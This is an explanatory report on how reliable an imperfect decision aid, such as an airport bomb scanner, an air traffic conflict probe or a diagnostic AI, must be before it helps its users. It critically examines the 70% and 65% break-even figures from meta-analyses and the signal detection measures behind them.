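# Reliability thresholds below which imperfect decision aids stop helping

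## What it means for a decision aid to stop helping

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a judgment or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Examples include collision warnings in cars, conflict alerts for air traffic controllers, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and AI models that suggest diagnoses. Almost all such aids are imperfect, meaning that some of their judgments are wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long asked how often an aid can be wrong before its users would do better without it. Engineers can measure an aid's error rate without involving users, but measuring its effect on users' decisions takes a separate experiment. Even an aid with a fairly low error rate can leave its users worse off.

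At airports, for example, explosives detection systems for cabin baggage analyse the X-ray image of each bag and draw a red frame around any area that might contain explosive material. In some countries, a screener then looks at the image with any frames and decides whether to clear the bag or send it to a colleague for a closer search. The screener can clear a framed bag if the frame surrounds something harmless, and can stop a bag that has no frame. The screener also has to find guns and knives, which the system does not detect.

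### The four outcomes and the terms that rest on them

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested professional screeners with a simulated scanner whose error rates resembled those of machines in service. About 12% of the bags held a bomb, a far higher share than in ordinary passenger traffic. Scaled to 100 bags, the scanner's record looked like this:

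| | Scanner draws a frame | Scanner draws no frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in the bag | 9 hits | 3 misses | 12 |
| No bomb in the bag | 6 false alarms | 82 correct rejections | 88 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The names in the cells come from signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments tell real events from background noise. Every judgment a yes-or-no aid makes falls into one of the four cells, and most terms for describing imperfect aids refer to different ways of combining the counts in those cells.

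Reliability (r) is the share of all cases the aid gets right. It does not measure how often the machine breaks down. This scanner's reliability is 91%, because its hits and correct rejections add up to 91 of the 100 bags. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the word in the same sense.

Other measures use only part of the table. The scanner's hit rate is 75% (it framed 9 of the 12 bombs), and its false alarm rate is about 7% (it framed 6 of the 88 bags without a bomb). Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is 60% (9 of 15). The base rate, the share of cases in which the event is present, is 12%. A broken scanner that never drew a frame would still be 88% reliable on these bags, since 88 of the 100 hold no bomb.

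Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), avoids that problem. It measures how well an aid or a person separates events from non-events, regardless of how readily they say yes. A d′ of zero means that alerts are no more common on bombs than on harmless bags, and the scanner in the table has a d′ of about 2.2. If designers set a scanner to draw frames on weaker evidence, it frames more bombs and more harmless bags, but its sensitivity stays the same. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes an experiment with two such settings. One had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and the other had rates of 60% and 5%. Both have a d′ of about 1.9.

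The remaining terms describe what the person does. Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alert, as when a screener sends a framed bag for a closer search. Reliance is holding back when the aid gives no alert. Dependence covers both, though much of the newer writing on AI uses "reliance" for all of this. None of these words means trust. As *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses, compliance and reliance refer to observable behaviour and imply no particular psychological cause. A screener ordered to send on every framed bag can comply fully while distrusting the machine.

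Huegli and colleagues counted compliance as the share of alerts, true or false, after which the screener reported a prohibited article. That count includes bags the screener would have stopped anyway. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, instead measures how much an alert changed people's readiness to report a target, compared with their readiness without any aid. Zero means the alert made no difference.

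### Three yardsticks for joint performance

Joint performance is how well a person decides with the aid. Researchers compare it with three baselines: the person alone, the aid alone, and the better of the two. Unaided accuracy (h) is the person's accuracy without the aid. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it "augmentation" when the pair beats the person alone and "synergy" when it beats both the person and the aid. Other papers, including *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), use "complementarity" for a pair that beats both.

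The same aid can count as helpful by one yardstick and unhelpful by another. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The aid improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but they still did 4 points worse than the AI alone. In the same experiment, people classifying photographs of birds used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. Their accuracy rose from 81% to 90% with the AI, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone.

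In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, half the time with an aid that classified 85% of the bags correctly. In each block of 60 bags, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon. The novices were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

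| Task | Person alone | Aid alone | Person with aid | Beats person alone? | Beats aid alone? | Beats the better of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | yes | no | no |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes | yes | yes |
| Luggage X-rays | 88.3% | 85% | 86.3% | no | yes | no |

The loss in the luggage experiment is only two points, though statistically significant. It is still odd, because Rieger and colleagues had warned the participants that the aid could make both kinds of error and had told them to decide for themselves whether to follow it. Anyone who ignored it should have lost nothing. The participants evidently did not ignore it, since they became readier to report a weapon when they had the aid, as one would expect when most of an aid's errors are false alarms. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, so the aid did harm as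 measured by percent correct but only failed to help as measured by sensitivity.

The hotel-review pattern is typical across many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and worse than the better of the two by 0.35, though the second figure comes from only the 171 results for which researchers had also measured the AI alone. Both analyses found very large differences between experiments, so a positive average doesn't guarantee that any one aid will help.

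In this report, an aid stops helping when people decide no better with it than without it. The break-even reliability, r*, is the reliability at which people perform equally well with and without the aid. Below r*, it makes their decisions worse overall.

In many settings, legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent people from handing the decision over entirely, so the useful comparison is between a person with the aid and a person without it. The scanner experiment that CASRA describes shows how comparing the pair with the aid alone, a stricter test, can mislead. At the setting that produced more alarms, the scanner marked 86% of the explosives. Screeners dismissed about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives, which are hard to recognise because they lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb, so the pair caught fewer of them than the scanner did. But a scanner deciding by itself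 would also have sent one in five harmless bags to a second search, which CASRA considers impractical, and it would have let guns and knives through. Screeners cleared most of the false alarms, and they still did substantially better on the hard targets with the aid than without it.

An aid can practically stop helping its user even while it is still much better at the task than they are. In a study by Wiczorek and colleagues, participants looked for a target digit in blurred images, in alternating blocks without and with a coloured cue. The weaker cues were right about 81% of the time, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.93. In the first pair of blocks, participants' sensitivity rose from 0.98 without these cues to 1.64 with them. In the second pair, after some practice, it was 1.41 without the cues and 1.46 with them, a difference that was not significant, although the cues were still far more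 sensitive than the unaided participants.

Break-even also depends on average accuracy across all cases. Even a very useful aid will lead people to abandon some correct answers. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that on trials where an AI gave misleading advice, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% in a task about art and from 51% to 44% in dermatology. Whether the aid helped overall depends on both these losses and the gains on trials where its advice was correct.

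### What accuracy leaves out

An aid can change how much time and attention a task takes without much changing the number of correct answers. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for failures. Some students had a spoken alert for the gauge and others had no aid. A flawless alert barely changed how well students told failures from normal readings, because they were already good at it. But it cut their response time from 0.82 to 0.42 seconds, a benefit that a measure of accuracy alone would have missed.

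Another group had an alert that caught every failure but also went off on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. These students were less accurate than the unaided group and took 1.91 seconds to respond. Their joystick control also suffered, even in the seconds before any alert sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that the students no longer took silence from the alert to mean that all was well, so they kept glancing at the gauge at the expense of the joystick task.

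The aid in the luggage experiment had a drawback, but it also led participants to stop searching weapon-free bags earlier and uncover less of the image. A shorter search is useful at a busy checkpoint, even if a few more answers are wrong.

Some harms fall outside the four outcomes. Huegli and colleagues tested several versions of their bomb scanner with identical hit rates, false alarm rates and reliability. In one version, all the false frames appeared on bags with nothing prohibited in them. In another, they appeared on bags that had a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image. Screeners missed more knives when the scanner put false frames on such bags.

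Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon drew on results for accuracy, response time and second tasks in a 2007 review. The question is whether they were right that, as Rein and colleagues restate the claim, an aid less than about 70% reliable is more likely to lower performance than to raise it.

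## Where the seventy percent figure comes from

In their 2007 review, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon examined how the usefulness of decision aids changes as the aids become less reliable. "Diagnostic automation" is their name for decision aids such as alarms and alerts. They collected published experiments and fitted a straight line to the results.

### How Wickens and Dixon found the crossing point

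Rein and colleagues, who later repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), list four conditions that a study had to meet:

1. Participants could see all the raw data that the aid used, and the aid did not hide any of it.
2. The experiment compared people using an imperfect aid with people who had the raw data and no aid.
3. The paper gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.
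4. Participants had seen the aid make errors in training, or at least knew that it was imperfect.

These conditions make the comparison fairer but limit where the result applies. The review does not cover aids that have information their users lack, such as sensors that work in the dark, or aids that users believe never err.

Wickens and Dixon report 20 studies in their review's abstract, while Rein and colleagues count 16 that met the conditions. Wickens and Dixon drew 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid from those studies. A study could supply several comparisons because researchers often tested more than one level of reliability or measured both errors and response times. Most comparisons concerned the task the aid was meant to help with, and the rest concerned a second task that participants did at the same time.

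Wickens and Dixon then gave each comparison an impact score:

| Impact score | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 | People did significantly better with the aid than without it |
| 0 | No significant difference |
| −1 | People did significantly worse with the aid than without it |
| 2 or −2 | People did significantly better (or worse) than with another aid in the same study that itself scored 1 (or −1) |

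"Significantly" here means that a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the aid made no difference. Suppose a study tests one aid that is 80% reliable and another that is 60% reliable. If people do significantly worse with the 80% aid than with no aid, and significantly worse still with the 60% aid, the 80% aid scores −1 and the 60% aid scores −2. Only a few comparisons received a score of 2 or −2.

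Finally, Wickens and Dixon ran a linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. Each point was one comparison, plotted by the aid's reliability and its impact score. The line sloped upwards, so more reliable aids tended to help more, and it crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70. The 95% confidence interval for that crossing point was 0.63 to 0.77.

The average fitted effect is zero at 70% reliability. Because the fitted line is straight, the effect changes gradually on either side of that point, and nothing in the analysis suggests that an aid suddenly turns harmful when its reliability slips from 71% to 69%. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about where the average line crosses zero, so an individual aid could easily have a break-even reliability outside it.

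### Why scoring by significance can mislead

Whether a difference is statistically significant depends on its size and on how many people were tested. Suppose an aid improves performance by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. A study that measures exactly this benefit with 12 people in each of two groups gets a test statistic (t) of about 1.2, below the 2.1 or so needed for significance, so the aid scores 0. With 40 people in each group, the same benefit gives a t of about 2.2, which is significant, so the aid scores 1.

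Published results show the same problem. Xu and colleagues (2007) tested an 83% reliable aid for detecting aircraft conflicts, and one of their measures showed a nonsignificant benefit of 1.06 standard deviations. Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) found a significant benefit of 0.43 standard deviations in an artificial detection task. Under the 2007 scoring rules, the larger benefit scores 0 and the smaller one scores 1. The scale also stops at 2, so it can't reflect the full size of the 6.46 standard deviation benefit that St. John and Manes (2002) found in a visual search task.

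A score of 0 also covers both large studies showing that an aid makes almost no difference and small studies that were inconclusive. Scores of 2 and −2 depend on which other aids the researchers happened to include. The 60% aid in the example above would have scored −1 if the researchers had tested it alone.

It is hard to say whether all this raises or lowers the crossing point, but it probably makes the result look more precise than it is, because a five-value scale squeezes very large and very small effects together.

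### The FAA's reanalysis

Rein and colleagues went back to the question to find out how accurate the FAA's Conflict Probe had to be before it would help. The tool predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Its warnings appeared only on the display of the controller who handles flight data. The FAA was considering showing them to the radar controller as well, but controllers generally believed that the tool gave too many false or unimportant alerts. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2013) later published a conference version of the report, *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance*.

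Rein and colleagues used the same four criteria for including a study as the 2007 review but applied them more strictly. They list eight studies from the review that they dropped. Four had no unaided condition that was properly comparable with the aided ones. Three compared unaided people with an average over several aids of different reliability, so they couldn't show the effect of any single level of reliability. One lacked the detail needed to calculate the size of the effect. Rein and colleagues say they kept nine of the original 16 studies, although nine kept and eight dropped would make 17. They added three others, two of them published after the review, giving them 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

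In place of impact scores they used a standard measure of effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (mean performance with the aid − mean performance without it) ÷ standard deviation

A positive d means people did better with the aid. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. Unlike a significance score, d does not grow just because a study has more participants.

The line that best fitted the 34 comparisons was:

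d = 7.11 × r − 4.64

Setting d to zero gives r = 4.64 ÷ 7.11, or about 0.65. Each additional ten percentage points of reliability goes with an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations. At 60% reliability the line predicts a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations, and at 80% a gain of about 1.0. Rein and colleagues also tried hit rate, false alarm rate and positive predictive value, but found no dependable relationship between those measures and an aid's benefit.

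They used bootstrapping to estimate how precisely the data determined the crossing point. A computer drew 34 comparisons at random from the original 34, allowing repeats, fitted a new line, and repeated the process a million times. The middle 95% of the crossing points ran from 0.39 to 0.72, an interval more than twice as wide as the one from 2007.

The lower end of that interval makes little practical sense. None of the aids in the analysis was less than 60% reliable, so a crossing at 0.39 lies far outside the range the experiments tested. On a task with two equally common answers, it would also mean that an aid could be wrong more often than a coin toss without harming someone who took its advice at face value. The interval is too wide to establish where the crossing lies.

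Two results from St. John and Manes influenced the line especially strongly. Without them, the crossing moved to 0.62 and the relationship between reliability and benefit became weaker, though it was still barely significant (p = 0.046).

Rein and colleagues describe their 0.65 as very close to the earlier 0.70. But nine of their 12 studies came from the earlier review, so the agreement is more a test of their new method than of the evidence.

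### How much experiments with similar aids disagree

Reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in effect size. Much of the remaining variation can be seen in the different effects found by experiments whose aids were about equally reliable. Besides the studies already named, the clearest examples come from Galster and colleagues (2001), who used an artificial visual search task, Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), who tested certified air traffic controllers, and Dixon and Wickens (2006), whose participants operated simulated drones. The table also includes Dixon and colleagues' experiment with the joystick and the spoken gauge alert. The last column gives the effect that the fitted line predicts.

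| Reliability | Experiment | Measured effects (d) | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Dixon and colleagues | −2.37, −2.23, −1.01, 0.37 | −0.37 |
| 64% | Dixon and Wickens | −0.78, −0.68, −0.43, −0.42 | −0.09 |
| 67% | Galster and colleagues | 2.89, 3.23 | 0.12 |
| 67% | Rovira and Parasuraman | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 95% | Hitchcock and colleagues | 0.43, 0.50 | 2.11 |
| 95% | St. John and Manes | 5.78, 6.46 | 2.11 |

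Between 64% and 67% reliability, the line rises by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the actual results in that range run from a loss of 0.78 to a gain of 3.23. Galster and colleagues' aid and Rovira and Parasuraman's aid had the same reliability, yet one produced a very large benefit and the other almost none. At 95%, the two experiments both found benefits, but those in one were more than ten times as large as those in the other, and the line passes between them without fitting either.

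In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, two alerts that were each 60% reliable had very different effects. The one with frequent false alarms produced the losses of more than two standard deviations. The other, whose only errors were misses, produced one loss of about one standard deviation and one small gain.

An aid's reliability is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a particular task. Rieger and colleagues' luggage experiment is a good check because neither analysis included it. The line predicts a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations from an 85% reliable aid, but the experiment's novices were slightly less accurate with such an aid than without it.

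### All the losses came from two experiments

The most serious weakness of the 0.65 figure is that its negative results came from only two studies. People did worse with an aid in nine of the 34 comparisons, and Rein and colleagues point out that all nine came from Dixon and Wickens's drone experiment and Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, which the same research group ran with very similar tasks. The other ten studies contributed 24 comparisons, of which 22 were positive and two were zero.

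Rein and colleagues say that the ten remaining studies, none of which found losses, would not allow them to locate a crossover. Every aid in the analysis that was less than 65% reliable came from one of the two studies with losses, so nobody can tell from these data whether the losses came from low reliability or from something about the tasks.

Fitting separate lines to the values that Rein and colleagues list makes the problem clearer. A line through the ten comparisons from the two studies with losses crosses zero at about 0.81. Even the 80% reliable aid in the drone experiment had slightly negative effects. A line through the other 24 comparisons reaches zero only at about 0.30, far below the least reliable aid in those studies, which was right 67% of the time. Neither estimate is very trustworthy, because the first rests on only ten comparisons and the second requires a long extrapolation.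 Still, the published crossing at 0.65 results from fitting one line to both sets of experiments and does not describe either set.

This also means that the bootstrap interval, though already wide, is probably too narrow. The bootstrap resampled individual comparisons as if they were independent, but many came from the same study and often from the same participants, with errors and response times entered as two points. Resampling whole studies would be more cautious. With 12 studies, about one sample in nine would then include neither of the two studies with losses, and would have no crossing within the range tested.

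The 2007 review had slightly broader evidence of harm. Five of its 16 studies reported at least one statistically significant cost from an aid, but Rein and colleagues had to drop three of those five because they lacked a direct comparison with unaided people. Wickens and Dixon also co-authored both experiments that supplied the losses in the reanalysis. The figure therefore depends heavily on one laboratory and one kind of task, though the experiments may well be sound and it is not improper for reviewers to include their own work.

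Rein and colleagues doubted that 0.65 was the right standard for Conflict Probe. Only one of their 12 studies dealt with air traffic control, and most tested people who were not experts. They suspected that experienced controllers, who already detect conflicts well, might do worse with an aid that was 80% or even 90% reliable. Their analysis gives some confidence that benefit rises with reliability, since the interval for the correlation between the two, 0.18 to 0.71, is entirely above zero. The break-even point is much less certain.

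### How later papers use the figure

No later meta-analysis seems to have re-estimated the reliability below which aids stop helping. The nearest is Schuler's (2024) dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, which pools experiments on how people respond to alarms. Schuler found that people more often follow alerts without checking them when more of the alerts are true, and more often check the raw information when the aid performs worse. These findings do not show when people would do better with no aid.

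Papers citing the review soon began to give different figures. In October 2007, Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cited it and an experiment by Maltz and Shinar for a threshold "around r = .75". They added that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite the review for a "critical threshold" between 70% and 75%. They say that aids below it "may" lead to more errors, but they don't mention the confidence interval or the FAA's reanalysis. Readers could easily mistake this range for the review's confidence interval, which runs from 63% to 77%.

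Some researchers have used the figure to design experiments. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment that lowered an AI's accuracy in assessing trajectories from 100% to 60%. The experimenters chose 60% because it lies below "the standard 70% threshold", which they describe as the point where poor automation begins to affect people. The figure has a different meaning in the original regression, where reliability matters at every level. An aid that is 90% reliable tends to help less than one that is 95% reliable, and 70% is the point where the average benefit reaches zero. Choosing an accuracy below 70% also does not guarantee that the aid in a given experiment is harmful, which the experimenters could establish only by including a group that works without it.

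The 70% figure can make an ordinary result look surprising. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) compared two versions of a fault-detection AI, one that showed people where to look and one that gave its verdict without an explanation. People were faster and more accurate when the AI showed them where to look. The paper calls this surprising because the AI was only 70% reliable, and cites the 2007 review as evidence that aids stop helping below that level. It also denies that the choice of comparison explains the discrepancy. But 70% is the supposed threshold itself, where the review predicts no benefit or harm on average, and a benefit falls well within the uncertainty of that prediction. Comparing two versions of an AI also cannot show by itself whether either is better than working alone.

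Some recent work on medical AI calculates a different kind of minimum accuracy, the accuracy needed to keep errors below a chosen rate. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, simulated nurses who take advice from an AI. In the main model, the error rate is the probability that the nurse follows the AI multiplied by the probability that the AI is wrong. For a novice on a complex task, the AI has to be about 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%, and about 78% accurate to keep them below 20%.

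Neither of Tajima's numbers is a break-even reliability, so neither can be compared directly with the 70% figure. The main model assumes that a nurse who decides independently is always right, so sometimes following an imperfect AI makes decisions worse, even if the AI is 89% accurate. Tajima also analysed a version in which nurses can be wrong on their own. That version includes the person's accuracy without the aid, which a break-even calculation needs and both regressions omit.

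## Overall accuracy, hit rate and predictive value as measures of reliability

Both regressions relate an aid's benefit to its reliability, so a threshold taken from either means little unless researchers all measure reliability the same way. Overall accuracy is the usual measure, but it can change greatly for the same aid depending on which cases researchers count.

### How each measure responds to rarer events

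The formulas use the counts of hits (H), misses (M), false alarms (FA) and correct rejections (CR):

- Reliability (overall accuracy) = (H + CR) ÷ (H + M + FA + CR)
- Hit rate = H ÷ (H + M)
- False alarm rate = FA ÷ (FA + CR)
- Positive predictive value = H ÷ (H + FA)

The hit rate uses only cases in which the event is present, and the false alarm rate only cases in which it is absent. Neither changes when events become rarer, provided the aid handles each kind of case as well as before. The other two measures mix both kinds of case, so they depend on the base rate, p:

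reliability = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false alarm rate)

positive predictive value = (p × hit rate) ÷ (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

Suppose an aid with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% classifies 1,000 cases. The last column shows the results for a second aid that never gives an alert.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% | Silent aid, base rate 5% |
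|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 400 | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Misses | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 50 | 80 | 95 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 450 | 720 | 855 | 950 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Reliability | 85% | 88% | 89.5% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 67% | 30% | undefined |

As the base rate falls from 50% to 5%, the share of alerts that are false rises from one in nine to seven in ten. Reliability rises slightly, because this aid recognises non-events better than events and non-events now make up most of the cases. For an aid with the opposite strengths, a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%, reliability would fall from 85% to 80.5%.

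The silent aid, like the broken scanner, is useless despite its high reliability. The FAA's fitted line, which crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65, would predict that the silent aid improves performance by 2.1 standard deviations. The silent aid also has higher reliability than the working aid. Compared with silence, each hit adds one correct judgment and each false alarm removes one, so a silent aid has the higher reliability whenever fewer than half of the working aid's alerts are true.

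### Two useful aids with low predictive values

*The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003), from the University of Cincinnati, describes an experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues in which participants watched a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for aircraft on a collision course. Three groups received cues that a collision course was coming, and a fourth received none. The cues were right 100%, 80% or 40% of the time, and the researchers told each cued group which figure applied. By the end of the session, the group with 100% reliable cues performed best, followed by the 80% group, the 40% group and the uncued group.

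The university calls the weakest cues 40% reliable, referring to their positive predictive value. Rein and colleagues list the same cues as 95% reliable because they also count as correct the harmless aircraft that appeared without a cue. Someone applying a 70% threshold would reject the cues on the first figure and accept them on the second. The hit rate was also 40%, and from these figures we can infer that only about 4% of the events were collision courses. An aid that never gave a cue would therefore have been right about 96% of the time, yet the real cues significantly improved performance.

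A predictive value of 40% can be useful when the base rate is much lower. Here, a cue raised the probability of a collision course from about 4% to 40%, which is a good reason to look harder. However, Joel Warm, one of the researchers, warned that unreliable cues in real workplaces might bring no benefit and weaken people's sustained attention.

St. John and Manes's weaker aid had an even lower predictive value, 23%. It was 75% reliable, with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%. About 9% of cases contained a target, so an aid that never gave an alert would have been right 91% of the time. But an alert from the weaker aid raised the probability of a target from 9% to 23%, and the absence of an alert lowered it to about 3%. In a search task, this information helps people decide where to direct their effort, and participants gained 1.02 and 1.84 standard deviations.

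### Why the other measures did not predict benefit

Rein and colleagues ran the same kind of regression with each of the other three measures, but used fewer comparisons because some papers did not report all the necessary counts.

| Measure | Comparisons | Correlation with benefit | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 34 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| Hit rate | 30 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Positive predictive value | 30 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
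| False alarm rate | 22 | −0.41 | 0.06 |
| False alarm rate, four comparisons removed | 18 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Aids with more false alarms tended to help less, but this trend depended heavily on four comparisons: the two largest gains, from St. John and Manes's better aid, and the two largest losses, from Dixon and colleagues' alert with frequent false alarms. Without those four, the trend reversed. Neither trend was quite statistically significant, and neither would be a sound basis for a design rule.

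With so few studies, failing to find a correlation is weak evidence that none exists. A correlation of 0.18 across 30 comparisons has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.51, which includes the 0.49 that Rein and colleagues found for reliability. Even that interval is too narrow, because the 30 comparisons come from only ten experiments. The data therefore can't show that predictive value is unimportant, or even that it matters less than reliability.

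Testing the measures one at a time also hides the trade-off between them. One of Dixon and colleagues' two alerts had a perfect hit rate, and the other had a perfect predictive value but caught only 20% of failures. Three of the four comparisons involving these alerts still showed losses. An analysis would have to consider hit rate, false alarm rate and base rate together, and 12 studies of very different tasks are too few for that.

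### The Conflict Probe and the correct rejections

The FAA's Conflict Probe can pass or fail a 65% criterion depending on how many correct rejections the evaluators count. FAA engineers tested it on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago control centres, shifting the aircraft in time to create enough conflicts. They defined a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. In the Chicago test, they counted every pair that came within 30 miles and 5,000 feet, about 11,000 encounters.

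Scaled to 1,000 encounters, the better of the two Chicago results comes to about 17 conflicts, nearly all of which the probe flagged in time, along with 52 false alarms and 931 correct rejections. Its reliability is 95%. Rein and colleagues also calculated a worst case that leaves out correct rejections:

worst-case reliability = H ÷ (H + M + FA)

By that formula, the same probe scores 24%. In the Washington test, the best results were 96% by the usual formula and 19% by the other. In both cases, the score is far above 65% by the usual formula and far below it by the other. A probe that never gave an alert would have scored about 98% in Chicago by the usual formula.

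Rein and colleagues argue that many of the correct rejections should not count. Controllers would not worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart and separated by 3,000 feet, so the lack of an alert tells them nothing new. But some correct rejections should count, because the lack of an alert for a pair that looks close can save a controller some checking. The Chicago probe would reach 65% if about 80 of its 931 correct rejections counted, or roughly one in twelve, but only controllers can judge whether that many were relevant.

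The 65% criterion has the same problem. Rein and colleagues note that some of the studies behind it reported no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95% of all events. The figures they list for Dixon and Wickens's drone experiment match its stated reliabilities only when correct rejections are omitted. Applying that formula to the other aids changes their order:

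| Aid | Reliability as listed | Reliability without correct rejections | Measured effects (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. John and Manes, weaker aid | 75% | 21% | 1.02, 1.84 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, 40% cues | 95% | 25% | 0.43, 0.50 |
| St. John and Manes, better aid | 95% | 64% | 5.78, 6.46 |
| Dixon and Wickens, weaker aids | 64% | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, 80% cues | 98% | 67% | 0.72, 0.89 |
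| Dixon and Wickens, better aid | 80% | 80% | −0.33, −0.02 |

Across the 30 comparisons that allow this calculation, the correlation between reliability and benefit falls from about 0.6 to almost zero. Omitting correct rejections ignores much of what an aid gets right, so it does not give a better measure. But the published line combines two different scales, so the evidence for a common crossing point is even weaker than its wide confidence interval suggests. The evidence that reliability matters within a single task is stronger. In all six experiments that tested two levels of reliability, people did better with the more reliable aid.

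To answer the question directly, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues planned an FAA study, *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2016), in which eight controllers would use the Conflict Probe at five levels of reliability, from 60% to 86%. They put the reliability of the version then in service at 62%, whereas much the same system had scored 88% and 12% in the Chicago baseline. Errors in the simulation setup kept reliability from varying as planned, and the controllers worked with settings expected to be less reliable than those in service.

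The controllers still used the alerts when they appeared on the radar display. They corrected poorly chosen altitude instructions more than twice as fast as when the alerts appeared only on the second display, which they were too busy to consult. However, some versions showed only the more serious red alerts on the radar display and left out the yellow ones, which included most of the false alarms. The alerts the controllers saw were therefore probably more reliable than the settings imply, so the result doesn't prove that an aid below 62% can help.

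The simulation also showed how hard it is to define an event. One controller noticed two aircraft due to pass about 6 miles apart and wondered why they had no red alert. By the 5-mile definition, the probe had made a correct rejection, but the controller considered it a miss. Several controllers later asked for warnings about near-conflicts, at distances of 5.5 to 8 miles.

### What sensitivity adds

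Sensitivity (d′) removes the dependence on the base rate. Its formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The formula assumes that the evidence an aid receives varies in strength but is stronger on average when an event is present, and that the aid gives an alert whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. d′ is the distance between the average strength of evidence for events and for non-events. For the aid with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12, whether events make up 50% or 5% of cases. The silent aid treats events and non-events alike, so its sensitivity is zero.

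Wickens and Colcombe also expressed their threshold of about 0.75 as a d′ of 1.35. The two are equivalent for an aid with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%, but not in general. St. John and Manes's weaker aid had those rates, and people did much better with it than without it.

Sensitivity (d′) helps explain why two aids in the FAA data had very different effects even though both were 95% reliable. St. John and Manes's aid had a d′ of about 3.3, while Hitchcock and colleagues' cues had a d′ of about 1.6. But sensitivity cannot explain every difference. Dixon and colleagues' two alerts both had a d′ of about 1.4, after a standard correction for rates of 0% and 100%. St. John and Manes's weaker aid had almost the same d′, but one of Dixon and colleagues' alerts produced losses of more than two standard deviations. People's reactions to false alarms and misses also matter, as do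 the demands of the second task.

Anyone calculating d′ still has to decide which non-events to count. The Chicago Conflict Probe has a d′ of about 3.9 if all its correct rejections are counted, but about 2.6 if only 80 are, the number that would bring its reliability to 65%.

### An AI's confidence can matter more than its accuracy

The measures so far treat all of an aid's answers as equally believable, but many AI models also report how confident they are. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It differs from calibration, which is how closely the confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who is always 100% confident when right and 99% confident when wrong. Their calibration is poor, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out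 every error.

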